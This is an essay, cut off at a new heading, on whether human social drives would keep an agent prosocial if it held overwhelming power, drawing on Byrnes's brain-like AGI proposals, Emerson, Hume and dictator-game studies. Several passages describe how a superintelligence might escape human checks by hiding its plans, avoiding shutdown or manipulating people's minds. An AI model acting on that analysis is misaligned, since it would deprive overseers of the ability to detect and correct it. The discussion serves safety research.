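# Whether social instincts stay prosocial in agents holding overwhelming power

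## What the question is and where it comes from

Social instincts are the inborn motives that draw people to one another and make them care what others feel and think. Much ordinary decency depends on them. People keep promises and tell the truth partly because they want others to think well of them, want to keep their friends, and feel bad when they hurt someone. These motives evolved among near-equals, who could watch one another, shame a cheat, and leave if shaming failed.

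It is much less clear whether the same motives would keep an agent prosocial if it were far stronger than everyone it deals with. Being prosocial here means benefiting others and respecting their wishes, even when this leaves the agent somewhat worse off. The question applies to dictators and has recently come up in AI research. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, proposes using human social instincts as the starting point for the motives of a future kind of AI. He also lists extreme inequality of power among the conditions that might make those instincts fail.

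### How a drive becomes a desire

An innate drive is a built-in source of reward or displeasure. Hunger is one example, since nobody has to learn to enjoy food after a day without any. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes takes the word "reward" from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. He uses it to mean a signal inside the brain. Eating cheese sets off this signal in a mouse if the mouse is hungry, but the cheese itself is not the reward. Byrnes thinks humans have dozens of innate drives and places them in the hypothalamus and brainstem, evolutionarily old regions deep in the brain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he calls these regions the "Steering Subsystem". He groups the cortex and several other areas into a "Learning Subsystem", which starts out more or less random and acquires its content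 during life.

On this account, desires are learned. When a reward signal arrives, whatever idea was active just beforehand comes to seem good in itself. A child who gets sweets at her grandmother's house soon wants to visit her grandmother. After enough visits, the desire also produces a habit, and she heads for the right cupboard without thinking. Byrnes holds that people promptly unlearn a desire once it stops predicting reward.

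USC Dornsife reports that participants in a study by University of Southern California psychologists came to care more about a person whose joy had been linked to rewards for the participants. The concern outlasted the rewards. Byrnes's rule also implies that it should eventually fade, and how quickly it fades matters a great deal for someone whom nobody can reward or punish any longer.

Thoughts can also trigger reward signals. In Byrnes's example, evolution could build a crude detector for a big spider in plain view, but no such detector can register a spider that has crawled behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider caused displeasure, people would learn to close their eyes for relief. He infers that the reward system itself generalises, so that believing a spider is near produces some of the displeasure of seeing one. In the same way, a person can feel pleased an hour after a conversation,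 on realising that a puzzling remark was a compliment, or feel ashamed while alone in a room.

### Belonging

The belonging drive is the innate need for lasting, accepting relationships, and people feel lonely when it goes unmet. Baumeister and Leary (1995) reviewed about three decades of research in *The Need to Belong* and argued that people need both frequent, pleasant contact with a few others and a stable bond in which each cares about the other's welfare. A student who has just moved to a new city may chat pleasantly with cashiers and classmates all week and still be lonely, because chatting with a cashier provides some of that contact but no such bond. They trace the need to survival, since groups could share food and guard against predators, and a lone individual who wanted the same resource as a group was at a severe disadvantage.

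Two details of their account bear on power. First, the need can be satisfied, so the motive to form more relationships should weaken once people have enough close ones. An agent with a drive of this kind might therefore want a few companions and have no desire to bond with the rest of humanity. Second, companions are replaceable, because a new friend or spouse should eventually satisfy the need as well as the old one did. Somebody with a wide choice of company can therefore replace a friend who criticises them.

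Neuroscientists have since found something similar in mice. *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis* describes two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus. One becomes active during isolation and drives the mice to seek company, and the other becomes active on reunion and produces a kind of social fullness. The parallel with hunger is close, though the strain of mice studied is exceptionally sensitive to isolation, so the effect may be weaker in other animals.

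### Self-esteem as a gauge

A creature that needs acceptance also needs a way to tell how accepted it is. In *Making Sense of Self-Esteem* (1999), Leary proposed that self-esteem is a gauge of how much other people value their relationships with us, an idea he calls sociometer theory. Signs of being valued less lower self-esteem, and the resulting bad feeling prompts the person to repair the damage. On this view, people who appear to be protecting their self-esteem are really protecting their place among others. Leary points out that events other people know about, or might learn about, affect self-esteem much more than events known only to oneself. This counts against the view that self-respect is a purely private judgement.

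The evidence that self-esteem tracks social acceptance is better than the evidence that people respond to rejection by trying to regain acceptance. *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders* (2016) reviews studies in which rejection lowered self-esteem and excluded people became more conformist and keener to make friends. In other studies, excluded people disparaged those who had excluded them, helped others less and became more aggressive, all of which are unlikely to win back acceptance. Self-esteem does not always change as expected either. In the experiment reported in *A boost in self-esteem after positive social evaluation*, favourable feedback raised participants' self-esteem, but unfavourable feedback produced no significant change.

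The 2016 study also proposes a rival, hierometer theory, in which self-regard tracks status, meaning the respect that others freely give. Higher self-regard then makes people more assertive, because those with high status can expect to win more contests. Two large surveys supported this theory consistently and sociometer theory only in part, but they measured everything at one time, so they cannot establish causation. The difference matters for powerful people because, under sociometer theory, feeling less accepted should prompt them to make amends, while under hierometer theory, feeling more respected should prompt them to push harder. Status is also distinct from power, which is control over what others need or fear, so a hated prison governor has plenty of power but very little status.

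### Approval

The approval drive is the innate reward of being thought well of by people one cares about. A cook who watches her guests' faces as they taste the food is hoping for this reward. Byrnes calls it "Approval Reward", and in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) he says it is strongest when he and another person, Zoe, are paying attention to each other. If Zoe feels good, he feels good, so he comes to want her to like him and what he is doing. The reward then generalises to when Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think.

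Byrnes attributes many behaviors to this one drive, including pursuing credit and status, avoiding blame and following social norms. He also thinks it explains how people carry out long plans. Someone who saves for three months to buy a car, he says, usually gets a reward straight away, from telling friends about the plan or imagining their admiration. Over time this grows into pride in one's virtues, such as honesty, kindness or fairness, that does not depend on anyone watching.

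Baumeister and Leary would treat the drive for approval as part of the drive to belong, because people must win approval before they can form and keep relationships. Byrnes suspects that loneliness has its own brain circuit. If he is right, power could disable one of the two drives and leave the other working.

### Sympathy

The sympathy drive, which Byrnes calls "Sympathy Reward", is the innate tendency to feel good at others' pleasure and bad at their suffering. A father, for example, has a better evening when his daughter comes home delighted with her exam results. The drive makes people want to relieve suffering, but Byrnes stresses that it also gives them a motive to avoid noticing it, because the easiest way to stop feeling bad about someone's pain is to look away. People can also come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as hardly a person, or decide that he is actually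 fine. Each of these responses shrinks the moral circle, the set of beings whose feelings engage an agent's social drives.

Sympathy can go wrong even at full strength. Caring about people's pleasure is different from caring about their wishes, so sympathy alone gives some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Most people would never do this, which Byrnes attributes to the approval drive.

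His account of approval and sympathy is more speculative than the work on belonging, because he derives both approval and sympathy from a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem whose neuron groups are still hypothetical. But the everyday behaviour is familiar, and most of the argument about power depends only on that behaviour.

### Why put such drives into a machine?

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns as the human brain does, with a reward function its programmers write. That function determines what counts as good or bad for the system, as innate drives do for people. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* (2026), Byrnes describes the reward function as a slot into which programmers can put whatever code they want. He argues that the wrong code would make the machine callously indifferent to human welfare.

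Greater intelligence would not fix this. Byrnes traces all human desires, including the desire for justice, back to innate drives. He compares this with MuZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. If its programmers set every reward to zero, MuZero would make random moves forever and would not start pursuing justice. Byrnes also doesn't expect a brain-like AGI to acquire an approval drive by accident. Today's chatbots show some approval-seeking behaviour because they learned largely by imitating people. A system that learns from rewards would have no such drive unless its programmers wrote one in, and nobody currently knows how to do that.

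In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too, and that human drives are the one known example of a reward function that sometimes produces compassion and honesty. He proposes using these drives as a "jumping-off point" rather than copying them faithfully. He would leave out, for instance, the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights.

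He keeps both sympathy and approval in the design because he thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous. A very capable agent that wanted only to maximise human pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. The approval drive is supposed to prevent this by giving rise to honesty, respect for other people's preferences and pride in both. The design therefore relies most on approval, the drive that most obviously depends on other people's opinion.

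Byrnes assumes that attempts to halt the development of AGI have already failed and that a superintelligent machine could disempower humanity if it wanted to. He thinks that situation would probably end in human extinction, and he is looking for the plan with the best remaining chance. He discusses three ways the plan could fail. First, the machine might draw its moral circle in the wrong place. Second, its desire for some outcome might gradually crowd out its virtues. Third, helpfulness and norm-following might depend on at least a slim chance of getting caught, and collapse once one side held nearly all the power. Byrnes presents the arguments about the third as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

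### The pessimistic argument

Overwhelming power here means power so great that its holder needs nothing from others, has no reason to fear being caught or punished by them, and can change what they think. The argument that social drives would not stay prosocial in such an agent has three premises.

1. Approval and belonging drives restrain people because others can notice misconduct and withhold something the wrongdoer needs.
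2. Overwhelming power removes that dependence.
3. What remains, sympathy and pride in one's virtues, fades or turns to other ends as power grows.

Therefore the drives would not keep such an agent prosocial.

The first premise is a claim about causes. Leary's observation about public and private events is consistent with that claim but does not prove it. People may behave well in front of others for several reasons, and if fear of losing approval or company is only a small part of why they do, removing that fear will change little.

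The drive to belong gives a reason to doubt the second premise, even though the premise looks true by definition. An agent that is lonely without companions still needs something from others. According to Baumeister and Leary, it needs companions who care about its welfare, and threats can make companions stay without making them care. An agent able to alter minds might make them care too, but whether that would satisfy the drive depends on what the drive responds to.

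The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is also broader than the view of Byrnes's pessimist. The pessimist doubts that pride can survive for long without real experiences of approval and of getting caught. The premise adds a claim about sympathy, namely that the powerful stop attending to the weak or come to see them as unimportant. It also covers the agent whose sympathy stays strong and leads it to override what people want for themselves. These are separate predictions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

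Optimists reply that the approval drive also produces pride in being honest or kind, and that an agent with this pride gains nothing by deceiving people or rewriting their opinions. Such an agent could stay decent even after losing every outside reason to do so.

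## What overwhelming power is

Whether an agent has lost every outside reason to behave well depends on what its power consists of. For example, a king whom no court can try still has a reason to treat his cook well, because he depends on him for food.

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that nobody simply has power. The claim means nothing until one says over whom, since the same person may dominate one neighbour and give way to another. He therefore starts from dependence. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things B can provide or withhold, and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. Emerson's central claim is that one person's power equals the other's dependence:

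- A's power over B = B's dependence on A
- B's power over A = A's dependence on B

The first quantity minus the second is A's power advantage.

Emerson says which factors raise or lower dependence but gives no scale for it, so the numbers here are illustrative. In his own example, two children have only each other to play with. Suppose each values an afternoon together at 10 points and an afternoon alone at 2, and dependence is the difference. Each child's dependence is 8, which gives the other a power of 8, so neither has an advantage. Then a third child moves in nearby and makes friends with A but not with B. A can now have an afternoon worth 7 without B, so A's dependence falls to 3 while B's stays at 8. A's power advantage is 8 − 3 = 5. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, even if neither child understands why.

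A's power over B is 8 before and after the newcomer arrives. A has gained no new way to threaten or reward B, so its whole advantage comes from B losing power over A.

Emerson lists four ways to restore the balance. B can lose interest in playing, so that an afternoon with A is worth only 5 to B and B's dependence drops to 3. B can befriend the newcomer, which also lowers B's dependence to 3. B and the newcomer can agree that neither will play with A unless A takes turns, so that A's only alternative is an afternoon alone and A's dependence rises back to 8. Or B can flatter A until A values B's company at 15, which also makes A's dependence 8. Emerson calls this method "giving status", and he points out that prestige is easy to give and that many people prize it.

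The first three methods fail against a strong enough agent. People cannot lose interest in food and safety, they have no alternative supplier if the agent controls every source, and a coalition has nothing to withhold from an agent that needs nothing. Flattery still works if the agent wants people to admire it. An approval drive would therefore give weaker people some power over a machine however strong it became, as long as the machine could not produce the admiration at will.

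### Power, status, dominance and prestige

Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, define power as unequal control over resources that others value, and count punishments among those resources. Choosing the team for a high-profile project gives a manager power only over employees who want to join it. Many older definitions equate power with influence. Max Weber, quoted in *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017), defined it as the probability that someone can carry out his own will despite resistance. Magee and Galinsky object that influence is an effect of power, and that a person can control a resource without using it to influence anybody. Their definition suits the question of how power changes behaviour because it doesn't define power by any behaviour.

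Status, unlike power, depends entirely on how others see a person, so an achievement that nobody notices brings none. Power can lead to status, but only if people respect the person for having it. A person with status and little power tends to struggle in negotiations, where resources count for more than respect. Someone with power and no status may seem not to deserve that power.

People can rise in a group through dominance, by frightening others, or through prestige, by having skills or knowledge that others respect. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) put 191 students who did not know one another into 36 groups and asked each group to rank 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. Feared students and respected students both gained influence over their group's answer, though their groupmates liked only the respected ones. Prestige is close to what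 Magee and Galinsky call status. Dominance differs from power, because a bully can frighten a group of friends without controlling anyone's pay or prospects.

An agent with overwhelming power could follow either path, prestige or dominance. *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues, 2025) describes prestige as deference that people give freely, typically to those able to benefit them. On that description, a machine that cured diseases might have enormous prestige and never frighten anyone, yet its power would be just as great as if people feared it.

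### The four parts

Overwhelming power is more than a large power advantage. It has four parts, and an agent can have some of them without the others:

- Independence: the agent needs nothing from others.
- Immunity: others cannot punish it.
- Concealment: others cannot find out what it does.
- Control of minds: the agent can reshape what others believe and want.

Independence and immunity both make the agent less dependent on others in Emerson's sense, because others have nothing to withhold and no harm to threaten. With concealment, the agent still depends on others, but its misconduct has no consequences. A shopkeeper who cheats his customers with a rigged scale still needs their goodwill, but he keeps it as long as they never check the scale.

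Control of minds works by removing the other party's resistance. Emerson describes a slow, unplanned form of this called cost reduction. People who must meet a stronger party's demands often change their own values until complying hurts less, and he suggests that this may help explain the submissiveness of people in low castes. An agent that could deliberately cause such changes would rarely meet resistance.

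The table compares five human relationships with a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person. Independence here covers only material needs, because an agent with a working drive to belong would still need company no matter how secure its supplies were.

| Who holds the power | Independence | Immunity | Concealment | Control of minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | No, relies on the staff's expertise | No, staff can complain, sue or quit | Slight | Persuasion only |
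| Absolute king | No, needs soldiers, officials and taxes | In law, but not from coups or assassins | Partial, since courtiers and servants see a great deal | Partial, through censorship and preaching |
| Slaveholder | No, lives off the labour of the enslaved | Wide in law, but revolt and escape remain possible | Some from outsiders, little from the enslaved | Partial, through fear and isolation |
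| Parent of an infant | Yes | From the infant, but not from other adults | From the infant, but not from other adults | Great, but slow and imprecise |
| Farmer with livestock | Partial, needs a herd but can replace any one animal | Nearly complete from the animals, but not from other people | From the animals, but not from other people | Taming and breeding |
| Superintelligence | Possible, once machines supply its electricity and repairs | Possible, if nobody can shut it down | Possible, if nobody can follow its reasoning | Possible, if it can persuade or manipulate almost anyone |

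None of the human cases has all four parts. The parent comes closest, because an infant can neither report a parent nor leave. But grandparents, neighbours and doctors can see the child, and the parent depends on them in other ways. Emerson argues more generally that what happens between two parties depends on the whole network of relations around them. People with power over the helpless nearly always live in a society of near-equals who can object if they abuse it. A superintelligence stronger than everyone would have no such society around it unless other machines of similar strength formed one.

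The entries for the superintelligence describe what might become true of it, and they need not all become true at once. A machine might learn to hide its plans long before it could operate without the people who run power stations.

### The ring of Gyges

Philosophers have imagined removing these restraints one at a time. In Plato's *Republic*, the character Glaucon presents the view that justice is a bargain. He says people would most like to do wrong without being punished and least like to be wronged without being able to retaliate. Since most people cannot secure the first or avoid the second, they agree not to wrong one another.

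Glaucon supports this with a story. A shepherd named Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting inwards. He gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man, and predicts that both would steal, kill and sleep with whomever they liked.

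The ring only conceals Gyges. He still depends on the queen's help, is safe from punishment only while nobody knows what he has done, and cannot change anyone's mind except by ordinary seduction. He also still wants approval, but he can steal unseen without risking his friends or his good name.

Glaucon's prediction conflicts with Byrnes's account of the approval drive, in which even imagining another person's disapproval is unpleasant. If Byrnes is right, some people wearing the ring would still feel ashamed. Glaucon's only evidence is his claim that nobody can imagine a man firm enough to resist. But he recognises that a just man who is honoured for his justice may only want the honour, so he proposes comparing a just man whom everyone thinks wicked with a wicked man whom everyone thinks just.

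### Hume's weaker creatures

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a case in which the victims cannot retaliate and nothing is concealed. He argues that the rules of justice, by which he mainly means respecting property and keeping promises, have authority only because they are useful, and he tests this by imagining situations in which they would be useless. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would have thought of property. After a shipwreck, people may take whatever will save them, no matter who owned it.

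Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He concludes that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. They could not own anything we wanted, and our compassion and kindness would be their only protection.

The humans in this example have immunity. Hume considers independence separately by imagining people who could each survive and reproduce alone. He says such a person would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. But he also assumes that this person loves only himself, so we can't learn from the example how independence would affect someone who felt sympathy. Neither Hume nor Glaucon considers an agent that can directly change what its victims think.

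Hume separates restraints of justice, which need a rough balance of power, from restraints of humanity, which do not. Respecting property and keeping promises fall under justice, because people do these things at least partly because the other side can retaliate or stop cooperating. The sympathy drive falls under humanity, since compassion needs no such balance.

The approval drive does not fit neatly on either side. In Hume's account, the creatures cannot retaliate, so their resentment has no effect on their masters. But a master who strongly disliked being hated would feel that resentment immediately. An approval drive could therefore give the creatures the influence Hume says they lack without making them any stronger, but only if the master cares what these particular creatures think of him.

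One objection is that Hume excludes the weak from justice too quickly. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, observes that children make no laws and yet can hold rights under the laws that adults agree on. *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* extends the point, arguing that a society founded on mutual benefit can include members who will never contribute anything. Such a society can protect these members but is not guaranteed to, and *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* treats the missing guarantee as a separate objection. In practice, adults protect other people's children partly by holding one another to the rules, but nobody can hold a single agent to the rules if it is stronger than everyone else.

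Another objection is that humanity, in Hume's sense, protects the weak poorly. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that it leads people to feel something for almost any suffering creature but to help mostly their own family and friends. Helping strangers makes a person admirable, but Hume's humanity requires it in only a few cases.

Sugden, an economist who works in Hume's tradition, defends Hume by pointing out that duties of humanity can be as strict as duties of justice. In Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, a father has a duty to care for his children and a rich man has a duty to help the destitute. Sugden thinks Hume would have considered the father's duty as binding as the duty to repay a debt, with the two differing only in what causes the feeling of obligation. This answers the charge that Hume leaves the weak with no moral claims,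 but not Zagorac's objection, because a strict duty doesn't protect the weak if the strong ignore it. Sugden notes that eighteenth-century British law required parishes to relieve the destitute out of local taxes, so the poor did not have to rely on kindness alone.

Hume himself gives the most damaging example. He writes that Europeans' great superiority over Native Americans tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same relation to Native Americans as humans do to animals, and that they threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". If compassion doesn't depend on a balance of power, it should have survived when justice did not. Perhaps the Europeans' compassion was too weak to compete with what they stood to gain, or perhaps their superiority wore it away. A stronger sympathy drive would fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

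## Why equals cooperate, and whether kindness needs a partner who can retaliate

The Europeans in Hume's example mistreated people who could no longer retaliate. According to the pessimistic argument, such cases are typical. Its first premise is that social drives restrain people only because others can notice misconduct and withhold something in return. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, shows how much that threat can achieve when both sides are selfish. Experiments in which the weaker side cannot withhold anything show how much kindness remains without that threat.

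### What the threat to stop cooperating is worth

Suppose a winemaker and a miller trade wine for flour every month, and each can cheat by adulterating what they send. If both are honest, each gains 3 points. If both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the other gains 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each trader gains more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they are both honest than if they both cheat.

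Two selfish traders who met only once would both cheat. If they trade every month, each can follow Grim, the rule of being honest until the other cheats and then cheating forever. Whether this keeps them honest depends on how much they care about the future. Let w be the value today of a point that arrives next month, so a trader with w = 0.9 would swap a point next month for 0.9 points now. In *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024) note that w can also stand for the chance of another round.

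- Staying honest is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).
- Cheating from now on is worth 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w).

Honesty is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, or w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A patient enough pair can therefore cooperate without any court, conscience or affection. Patience does not guarantee cooperation, though, because two traders who both expect to be cheated will both cheat.

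Now suppose the winemaker buys a share in another mill. He still gains 3 a month from honest trade and 5 from cheating an honest partner, but his fallback, what he gets each month once the miller stops trusting him, rises from 1 to 2.5. His threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8. If the fallback reaches 3, the threshold is 1, and he will cheat if he discounts the future at all. Above 3, he earns more without the miller's trust than with it, so the miller can't give him a reason to be honest, however patient he is. The miller's own threshold stays at 0.5 throughout, so he has as much reason to be honest as before.

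Concealment has a similar effect. Put the fallback back at 1 and let w be 0.9, so that staying honest is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The winemaker waters his wine so slightly that the miller notices only with probability p each month, and the miller sends good flour until he notices. Call the value of this plan V. The winemaker gains 5 this month. After that, he either gets 1 point a month forever, which is worth 10, or carries on as before:

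V = 5 + 0.9 × [10p + (1 − p)V]

Cheating and honesty are equally good when V = 30, which gives 18p = 2, or p = 1/9. If the miller has less than about an 11% chance of noticing each month, cheating leaves the cheater better off.

A trader who has both advantages is harder to restrain than either one alone would make him:

| Winemaker's fallback | Lowest w at which he stays honest, if the miller always notices | With w = 0.9, cheating pays if the monthly chance of detection is below |
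|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 22% |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 3 | 1 | Cheating pays even if detection is certain |

The fallback measures independence, and p measures how well others can see through concealment. If the miller could also have the winemaker fined, so that each month without trust left the winemaker with 0 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 0.4. A winemaker immune from fines would lose that extra reason to be honest. If the winemaker could control the miller's mind and persuade him that wine ought to taste watery, the calculation would no longer matter, because the winemaker would collect 5 points every month.

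Inequality of wealth can undermine cooperation in the same way. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) analyses repeated games in which each player receives an income every round and decides how much of it to put into a common pot, which is then multiplied and shared equally. With two players and a multiplier of 1.6, each point a player contributes returns 0.8 to her and gives 0.8 to her partner, so she loses 0.2. A player with an income of 90 loses 18 by contributing everything, while a partner with an income of 10 can give her at most 8 in return. Full cooperation therefore leaves her worse off than no cooperation, however much she values future rounds. By the paper's formula, full cooperation in this game requires the richer player to have no more than four times the poorer player's income, even if both value the future as much as the present.

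Cooperation depends on the players' multipliers as well as their wealth. Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people online and paired them for at least 20 rounds. In some pairs, one player's contributions were multiplied by 1.9 and the other's by 1.3. When the more productive player also had the larger income, most of the richer players matched the share of income that their partners gave, even though this meant giving three times as much money. When the less productive player had the larger income, cooperation quickly broke down. The formula explains the difference, because the more productive player loses only 0.05 per point contributed and can gain from cooperating even if she is up to 13 times as rich as her partner. The less productive player loses 0.35 per point, so she can gain only if she is no more than about 2.7 times as rich.

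A strong agent might therefore go on helping weak partners for selfish reasons if it gave up almost nothing by doing so. But every version of the game has a limit on how unequal the players can be and still cooperate. Hauser and colleagues prove that cooperation becomes impossible once one player's share of the income is large enough, and in their simulations it also failed to evolve when one player had nearly everything.

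### Why cooperation paid our ancestors

People often help others without working out what they will gain, so the selfish trader is a poor model of them. Evolutionary accounts explain how the incentives that lead selfish traders to cooperate could also have produced creatures that like helping.

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that natural selection can favour helping an unrelated individual who is likely to help in return. He suggested that gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats evolved to manage such exchanges. A person with these feelings behaves roughly like the Grim strategy but is usually more forgiving. Parental care needs a separate explanation, since an infant carries its parents' genes and need not repay their care.

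Partner choice can encourage cooperation without retaliation. If a hunter keeps too much of the meat, his companions can hunt with someone else. Sznycer, in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, argues that our ancestors' survival depended partly on how much their companions valued them, and that pride, shame and guilt evolved to manage that valuation. On this view, pride pushes people to do things others will value, and shame makes them limit the spread of discrediting information about themselves.

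There is good evidence that pride tracks other people's opinions. *Pride*, a summary of work by psychologists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and elsewhere, describes tests in 16 nations and 10 small-scale societies. In each nation, one group rated how highly they would think of somebody with a certain skill or trait, and another group rated how proud they would feel to have it. The two sets of ratings were closely correlated. When Indians and Americans disagreed about what was admirable, people's pride followed the opinion of their own country. The researchers conclude that pride gives the people around you "a vote" in what you do. People rated imagined situations, so the results show what they expect to feel more directly than what they would do.

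A person nobody could match in a fight might ignore that vote. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm explained how small foraging bands dealt with such people. When a man began to bully others or give orders, the others mocked him, disobeyed him, moved away from him and, in extreme cases, killed him. Boehm thought that foragers did have the desire to dominate, but stayed equal because they were always ready to combine against anyone who tried. In the winemaker's terms, a coalition worsens a strong man's fallback until he needs the others again.

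In *Formidability and the logic of human anger* (2009), Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides treated anger as a way of bargaining for better treatment by threatening to do harm or to stop helping. They predicted that people with more to threaten would get angry more readily, and found that physically stronger men were more prone to anger, won more of their conflicts and felt entitled to better treatment. This suggests that even after people have learned to cooperate, they demand more than equal treatment when they could enforce it. An agent with the same disposition and overwhelming power would demand a great deal.

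### Where a drive came from and what sets it off

All of these accounts explain kindness by its benefits to the kind person. The main objection to the first premise is that a drive can persist without producing the benefits that led it to evolve. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but it responds to an attractive partner rather than to the chance of conception, so couples who use contraception still feel it.

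The approval drive could work the same way. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, suggest that people care about appearing fair because it usually brings cooperation and prevents punishment. They think this concern is largely automatic, so people cannot switch it off when it serves no purpose. Their example, borrowed from the philosopher Jon Elster, is that most people would not pick their noses in view of strangers on a passing train, even though they will never meet them again.

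Sell and colleagues found that stronger men were more in favour of using military force abroad. A man's strength doesn't affect whether his country will win a war, so his attitude seems to follow a rule that made sense in small groups, where his strength would have helped decide the fight. If old instincts can make people aggressive when they have nothing to gain from it, they can also make people considerate in the same situation.

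How reassuring this is depends on what triggers each drive. According to Sznycer, people feel shame when others might learn something discreditable about them and think less of them. They feel guilt when they have put too little weight on the welfare of someone valuable, whether or not that person will ever find out. An agent that could conceal everything would therefore escape most shame but could still feel guilty.

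The word "valuable" is a problem, however. Sznycer writes that the mind decides how much weight to give another person's welfare partly from that person's ability to help or harm. If so, the drive responds partly to weakness, and a powerful agent could care little about weak people even though its instincts were working exactly as they evolved to. The objection succeeds fully only for drives that respond to something weak people still have, such as a face that shows pain or an opinion of the agent's conduct.

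The Santa Barbara researchers expect pride to adjust gradually when someone moves to a community with different values. In Byrnes's account, people also unlearn a desire when it stops predicting reward. So the inborn reaction to being disliked could last for life while the habits built on it, such as keeping small promises, slowly disappear.

### Giving to someone who can do nothing

Economists can use the dictator game to test whether kindness needs a partner who can retaliate. An experimenter gives one person, the dictator, some money and lets her share it with a stranger, who has to accept whatever he gets and normally never learns who she is. A selfish dictator would keep everything. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the published experiments and found that dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average, and that 36% of them gave nothing.

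Kindness therefore does not require a partner who can retaliate, although people are more generous to one who can. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. When Forsythe and colleagues had students play this game and the dictator game for real money in 1994, the students offered more if the recipient could refuse.

Giving to a powerless stranger could come from care for the stranger or from a wish not to look selfish. To separate the two motives, Dana, Cain and Dawes asked 40 students to divide $10 with an anonymous student in the same room. Before any recipient had heard about the game, they offered the students doing the dividing another option: take $9 and leave, and the recipient would get nothing and never know there had been money to share. Someone who cares only about money should refuse, because she can keep the full $10, and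 so should someone who cares about the recipient, because she can keep $9 and give him the last dollar. Eleven of the 40 accepted, and nine of those eleven had been planning to share.

A second experiment added a version in which the recipients would never learn about the game, even if the dictator played it, because the experimenters slipped any gift into the payment for another task. Only one dictator paid to leave that version. So those who paid to leave the other version were probably trying to keep the recipient from expecting something and being disappointed, rather than to escape an awkward decision.

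Dana and colleagues describe an older experiment in which the person in need had more at stake. In 1973 Samuel Gaertner had a man with an African American accent phone white Americans, say that he had dialled the wrong number with his last coin, and ask them to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask. Gaertner concluded that liberals were more worried than conservatives about appearing racist if they refused.

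In one comparison, dictators gave much less when even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, compare an ordinary game run by Forsythe and colleagues with a double-blind version run by Hoffman and colleagues. In the ordinary game, 70% of dictators gave something and recipients got 24% of the money on average. In the double-blind game, only 36% gave anything and recipients got 9.2%. On these figures, about 15 of the 24 percentage points depended on somebody being able to see who gave what. That estimate is rough, because in 1998 Bolton and colleagues found no significant effect from hiding dictators' choices from the experimenter.

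Koch and Normann then tried to remove every remaining observer. Each dictator received an envelope with ten £1 coins and ten metal discs of the same size and weight, and put any ten of the twenty objects into a return envelope. Two people in each session received only discs, so even a session that returned no money would not have proved that any particular person was selfish. The experimenters posted the returned coins to people picked at random from British telephone directories. Half of the intended recipients were to get a full explanation of the game, and the others were to get only the coins, with no sign of where they came from.

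The explanation made almost no difference to giving. Forty-two per cent of dictators gave something when the recipient would get an explanation, and 36% did when the recipient would not. The average gifts were 10.3% and 9.4%, respectively. With only 36 dictators in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, about a third of the dictators in the no-explanation group gave money to people who could not thank them, blame them or even know that anyone had made a choice.

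This seems to contradict Dana's finding that the recipient's knowledge matters. One possible explanation is that Koch and Normann's dictators knew that nobody could trace their choices, so those who would have given for appearances had already decided to keep the money. Dana's recipients also sat in the same room as the dictators, whereas Koch and Normann's were strangers opening their post at home.

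The giving that remains in the double-blind game may not all come from care. Koch and Normann list other private motives, including the pleasant feeling of having given, the wish to think well of oneself and the avoidance of guilt. People who know that researchers are studying them may also give because they assume that is the point of the exercise. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* discusses an experiment in which 60 people had a chance to share casino chips with a stranger and did not know that anyone was studying them. None of them gave away any chips. This is one study of one population, but it suggests that 10% may overstate how much people give to strangers when nobody expects them to.

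### When the strong can also take

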